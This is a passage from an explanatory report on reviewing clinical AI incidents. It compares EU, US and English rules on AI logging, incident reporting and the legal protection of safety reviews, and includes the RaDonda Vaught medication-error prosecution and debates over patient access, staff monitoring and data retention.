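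The practical difference from AI Morbidity and Mortality is smaller than the new name suggests. Mui and colleagues also want their reviews to take place within existing safety structures. Their form would be a useful supplement to the London Protocol because it reminds busy ward or practice staff to save the prompt and output before they disappear. The four-part classification could help an organisation compare hundreds of cases, but there is not yet evidence that different reviewers would use it in the same way.

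Neither proposal's method of analysis would have established the cause in the Texas cases. A skilled group could list the possible causes, as Ralph's lawyers did, but could not choose among them without the positions and images from the operating room. Requiring TruDi to store those data would have helped both patients more than any classification. In London, the basic evidence probably still exists, since the hospital should have its original document and Anima may have the input and the first draft. The practice mainly needs Anima to hand over what it has.

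## Rules on keeping AI logs, reporting incidents and protecting reviews

The London practice needed its supplier to hand over stored documents, and the Texas patients needed instrument positions that the navigation system may never have saved. Each country's law, and how it classifies the software, determines whether a company must store such data and who may see it. The European Union has written the most detailed rules, but its requirements for keeping AI logs don't yet apply to medical devices.

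### Two European laws

Since 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has covered software with a medical purpose. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes medical software that an outside body must assess before sale. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compares what the two laws require once a product is in use.

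Device law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to a national authority. The deadline is two days for a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Manufacturers must report even if they are unsure whether an incident qualifies, and may send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate and submit a final report. They must also report a significant rise in minor incidents, which the AI Act does not require.

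The AI Act's main addition is a requirement that high-risk systems automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. In the comparison by Shojaei and colleagues, only the AI Act requires automatic logging.

The AI Act also requires incident reports, with similar deadlines, but for medical devices Article 73 limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights. A manufacturer would report a missed cancer under device law alone, but might have to report under both laws if its software missed more cancers in one ethnic group than in others. Shojaei and colleagues list both sets of deadlines when they discuss missed cancers, which makes the AI Act's reporting duty look wider than it is.

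The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025. Hospitals must tell the manufacturer about a serious incident "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation until the authorities know about the incident. The draft also counts indirect harm, such as when a physician acts on a wrong analysis, according to another law firm, Jones Walker. This is sensible for clinical AI, because its advice rarely injures anyone until a person acts on it.

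### A missed prostate cancer

Shojaei and colleagues apply the rules to a program that reads MRI scans of the prostate. If the program rules out significant cancer with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis. All other scans go to a radiologist. Shojaei and colleagues recommend logging the program's decision, its confidence score, the model version, the scanner settings, the time, and anything users did or noted.

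Suppose the program clears a man's scan in March 2029, and in November 2030 his doctors find a cancer that was already visible on it. No radiologist read the scan, so there is no override to examine and no colleague who remembers the case. The AI output log is the only direct record of the decision, but the six-month minimum for keeping it ended in September 2029, 14 months before the cancer was found. The manufacturer must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so reviewers could learn how the program worked, but they might not be able to find out what result it gave for this man.

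Six months is too short a time to keep logs for any disease that can take years to reappear. The breast-screening researchers waited up to 39 months for interval cancers to appear. Hospitals can keep the evidence longer by saving the output in the radiology record. Shojaei and colleagues suggest doing this in a few fixed fields: the output, whether anyone overrode it, and a brief reason.

They also suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, since otherwise nobody would notice a missed cancer until the patient became ill. A small sample with no missed cancers would be weak evidence that the program was safe. If the program clears 1,000 men a year and misses cancer in ten of them, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

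Once the hospital suspects a serious incident, its staff should preserve the scan, the program's output and the heatmap that marks suspicious areas, and avoid fixing the software locally during the investigation. To protect patients without changing the software, the hospital could send every scan to a radiologist instead of relying on the program.

The manufacturer leads the investigation because it knows the model and can correct it at every hospital, but it also has a commercial interest in the findings. Hospital staff may know things that the manufacturer doesn't, such as a recent change to the scanner's settings. If the hospital only forwards its files and waits, the investigation could miss such details.

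### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act. The main high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the law firm CMS.

| Duty for medical-device AI | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
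| Report and investigate serious incidents under device law | Manufacturer | Already applies |
| Build automatic logging into the system | Manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Manufacturer and hospital | 2 August 2028 |
| Report breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act | Manufacturer | Formally August 2026, probably 2028 in practice |

The last row is uncertain because the amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 73. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that accompanied the draft guidance, gives August 2026 as the article's starting date. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until 2028, so it is unclear which medical devices Article 73 could cover before then.

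If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before August 2028, the Act will not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. A clinic could buy a unit of that model in 2031 and still have no duty under the Act to keep its logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which should include those in many public hospitals. The Act may also come to cover other systems that are updated often, depending on which updates regulators consider significant.

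The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. Among other provisions, the Commission may limit manufacturers' duties to build in logging and keep logs, but not hospitals' duty to keep them. Device law has no clear equivalent to automatic logging, so the Commission would find it hard to justify removing that requirement. If it did, hospitals would still have to keep logs that their software might not produce.

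A document summariser like the one in London could fall outside all of these rules even in an EU country. Devices in the lowest class generally need no outside assessment, so the summariser would not count as high-risk under the AI Act on that basis.

### American reports and their gaps

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act's logging duty. Its device rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and doctors' offices don't have to report at all. Reports in the FDA's database often lack basic facts about the event, as the studies of its AI reports found.

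The rules also cover only devices. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category, mainly software whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a report from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, adds that many administrative and note-writing tools are outside the FDA's authority and may face no federal regulation. Yet a false entry in a note can mislead the next doctor as badly as a faulty device can.

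Voluntary schemes fill some of the gaps. In September 2025 the Joint Commission published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. They advised hospitals to monitor their AI tools and report safety events involving them confidentially to an independent body. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance counts near misses and declining performance as safety events. Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to be accredited.

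One such body is ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical safety. In August 2026 it opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network could reveal that twenty hospitals had each seen the same fault once. As with NASA's aviation reports, though, a rise in the total might only mean that more hospitals had joined.

Hospitals first have to notice that AI was involved in an incident. Patients often can't tell, so they may report a wrong diagnosis without mentioning the program behind it. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When somebody ticks it, a clinician with AI expertise and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review. They work with the two people already responsible for that tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. Concerns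 that aren't safety events, such as a screen that's awkward to use, go into a separate database.

This addresses a weakness of the Veterans Affairs rules, which often had no clinical owner, and spares staff a second reporting system. But a flag works only if the person filling in the form knows that the tool uses AI, so Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every tool in the hospital. One of the three authors works for Duke Health's AI governance programme. The report gives no figures on whether the flag led to more reports or fewer injuries.

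In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) warned that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Staff could use two general-purpose chat tools in patient care, but the officials who approved the tools had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety. That centre helped to develop modern root-cause analysis, so the VA had the expertise but had not connected the two groups. The warning was preliminary and did not establish how often the tools had caused errors, which would be hard to find out without a tracking system.

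### Legal privilege for safety work

American hospitals can protect some of their incident reviews under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act created patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports from many hospitals. ECRI runs one. If a hospital conducts an interview or writes an analysis for such an organisation within its own safety system, the material is privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain it or use it in court.

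The privilege does not cover original records. In the invented sepsis case, the patient could still seek the chart, the audit log and the AI output log. Copying the AI output log into a privileged report wouldn't make the original privileged. The privilege also does not cover a report that the hospital wrote to meet a separate legal duty, such as a report to a state regulator. In a criminal case, a judge can order disclosure after privately examining the material and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

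AI makes the boundary harder to apply. If reviewers rerun the software to see whether it repeats its advice, the rerun is part of their analysis and may be privileged, while the original output isn't. If the hospital failed to store the original, the only useful approximation of it could be in a file that the patient can't see.

Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider further legal protection so that hospitals can share information about AI incidents without fear of being sued. This could help hospitals learn from each other, but it would need the same exception for original records, because otherwise a hospital could keep evidence out of court by reporting it.

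### England's safe space and new proposals

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates patient-safety problems across England without assigning blame. It can require people to give evidence, but the "safe space" rules in the Health and Care Act 2022 forbid it to disclose what it gathers, apart from specified exceptions such as an urgent risk to patients. Anyone else who wants the material, including a coroner, must apply to the High Court. The court weighs the interests of justice against the risk that disclosure will make people less willing to speak to investigators.

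HSSIB carries out a small number of national investigations, so few incidents get this protection. A hospital's own review has no equivalent protection, and English hospitals have a legal duty to tell patients about serious safety incidents.

| Material | US review for a patient safety organisation | HSSIB investigation | English hospital's own review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs and chart | Available from the hospital | Available from the hospital | Available from the hospital |
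| Staff interviews | Usually protected | Usually protected | A court or coroner may obtain them |
| Reviewers' analysis | Usually protected | Working papers protected, final report published | The hospital may have to share it |

In 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The legal protection could move too, but staff might trust it less, as American pilots did when the FAA collected their reports.

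HSSIB has announced an investigation of AI scribes in hospitals (Taylor, 2026, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*). Its findings could be especially useful because the usual medical device rules may not cover these products. Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, recently explained that software is not a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

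The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the British government, published its recommendations on 10 September. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists several that would affect incident reviews:

- more regular reports on how AI devices perform, including any decline;
- improvements to Yellow Card, the national scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices;
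- contracts that divide responsibility for safety between manufacturer and hospital;
- fines for manufacturers that break the law;
- a route to redress for patients who receive poor care.

Contracts may help local reviewers most. A practice could make access to inputs, outputs and version histories a condition of buying a summariser, so it would not depend on the supplier's goodwill after an incident. But a small practice has little bargaining power, so standard national terms would work better than thousands of separate negotiations.

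HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence thought the current rules insufficient to ensure safety and performance, and that 65% wanted more monitoring of products in use. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* counts 761 responses. People who answer a public call for evidence have usually noticed a problem, so these percentages don't measure the opinion of clinicians or patients in general.

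The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its testing programme. The new phase will concentrate on monitoring devices already in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Accepting a recommendation doesn't create a legal duty, so hospitals and manufacturers will have to wait for the details. A critic quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* regrets that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law, since doctors may take the blame for software errors.

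### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

A computer's record of overrides was part of the main evidence in the best-known American prosecution over a medication error, which involved an electronic drug cabinet rather than AI. In December 2017 Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, and a doctor had ordered the sedative Versed. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, typed "VE" into the cabinet and didn't find the drug, because it was listed under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override function, which gave access to more drugs without the usual check, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

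Prosecutors treated the override as evidence of recklessness. Vaught said that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get round delays during a change of record system, and that Murphey's care alone had involved at least 20 of them in three days. If so, overrides were routine on that ward, and using one is weak evidence of recklessness. A jury that saw only the entry for the fatal dose would not know how common overrides were.

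Other evidence against Vaught was stronger. The vial's cap warned that the drug was a paralysing agent. Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse must mix with liquid, while Versed is already a liquid. Vaught also left Murphey without checking how she was responding to the drug. These were missed steps regardless of the ward's habits, and Vaught admitted her mistake. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

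Nurses' organisations warned that the verdict would make staff hide their errors. Vaught had told colleagues what happened as soon as she realised, and her openness helped build the case against her. It is hard to measure how many nurses have since kept quiet about errors, because unreported errors usually don't appear in the statistics.

But secrecy did harm in this case too. Vanderbilt should have reported the error to state and federal regulators but initially did not. The medical examiner, who had not been told about the vecuronium, first recorded a natural death. The hospital settled privately with the family. Federal inspectors learned of the error from an anonymous tip about ten months after it happened. A state investigator testified that the hospital bore a heavy share of the responsibility, but prosecutors charged only the nurse.

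A root-cause review would have examined why typing two letters was enough to bring up a paralysing drug. Manufacturers have since introduced searches that require five letters, a change that neither Vaught's conviction nor the private settlement brought about. The longer search would protect patients from errors by tired nurses as well as careless ones.

### Confidentiality and the patient's right to know

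The argument for confidentiality is that reviewers depend on staff to explain what happened. If the doctor's answers in the invented sepsis case could end her career, her lawyer will advise her to say as little as possible, and the hospital may never learn that it has too few staff at night. Aviation offers limited immunity for the same reason. Staff have reason to fear being judged in hindsight, since mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly when AI had flagged the problem.

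Patients have a different claim to a review's findings. A man whose cancer the software missed may need to know what happened so he can choose his next treatment, find out whether other records are wrong, or seek compensation for lost earnings. A confidential review may improve care for future patients without telling him anything. Access also protects against hospitals that would rather not look closely, as Murphey's family found.

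Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that existing case law gives patients some help when records are missing. If a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the missing evidence would have counted against that party. This gives hospitals and manufacturers a reason to keep logs and stops them from benefiting by deleting them.

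The argument for an adverse inference from a missing log is strongest if a hospital deletes the log after a patient complains. It is weaker if the log expired on schedule before anyone suspected harm, and weaker still if the system never created one. A legal duty to log would strengthen the argument in that last case, because failing to create the record would itself be a breach. But an adverse inference settles who loses a lawsuit without establishing what happened. Reviewers who adopted it as a finding might redesign a program that had worked correctly, when the fault was that the warning went to the wrong doctor.

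Most of the conflict eases if patients can obtain the original records while the law protects interviews and deliberations. American privilege and the English safe space both roughly follow this division. The drawback for staff is that a log entry that looks bad is available to everyone, while the explanation may stay in a protected file. A patient's lawyer could learn that a doctor dismissed a sepsis warning after four seconds, but not that she then ran to a cardiac arrest. The doctor can explain this herself, but she may remember it less well years later.

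Hospitals could reduce the problem by disclosing context along with the log entry. If the log for the whole ward shows that doctors close most warnings within five seconds, a court should see that too. The hospital should also tell the patient the facts its review established, even if it doesn't reveal which staff member said what.

### Watching staff and storing patients' data

Logs detailed enough for a good review can also be used to monitor employees. A manager could rank doctors by how often they override advice or how quickly they close a warning. Penda's rankings helped to halve the share of visits that ended in a red alert, so this kind of feedback can change behaviour. But a doctor who knows that closing a warning after four seconds looks careless may leave it open for thirty while reading something else, which would make the log look better but be less useful to reviewers.

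The measures are also unfair to anyone who works away from a screen. Shojaei and colleagues worry that interpreting logs and documenting decisions under the EU's rules will add to radiologists' workload and their concerns about liability. A hospital could follow the airlines and let only a trusted gatekeeper link routine data to a name, while managers see totals for the ward. It would need exceptions for deliberate harm and for a clinician whose repeated errors endanger patients.

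Patients have their own reasons to object to long retention of AI output logs, which may contain their symptoms, test results and whole conversations, and are sometimes stored on a supplier's computers. The EU's data-protection law applies to this data alongside the AI Act. If a hospital with a steady number of patients keeps logs for ten years instead of six months, after ten years it holds 20 times as much data that could be stolen. Removing names helps only partly, because a rare disease and a date can be enough to identify someone in a small town.

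A hospital can keep different parts of an AI log for different lengths of time. It could store the short output, the program's version and the clinician's response in the patient's record for as long as it keeps that record. Large inputs could have a shorter limit, like the one suggested for scribes' recordings. For the man with the missed prostate cancer, this would preserve what the program concluded about his scan, and the hospital would normally still have the scan.
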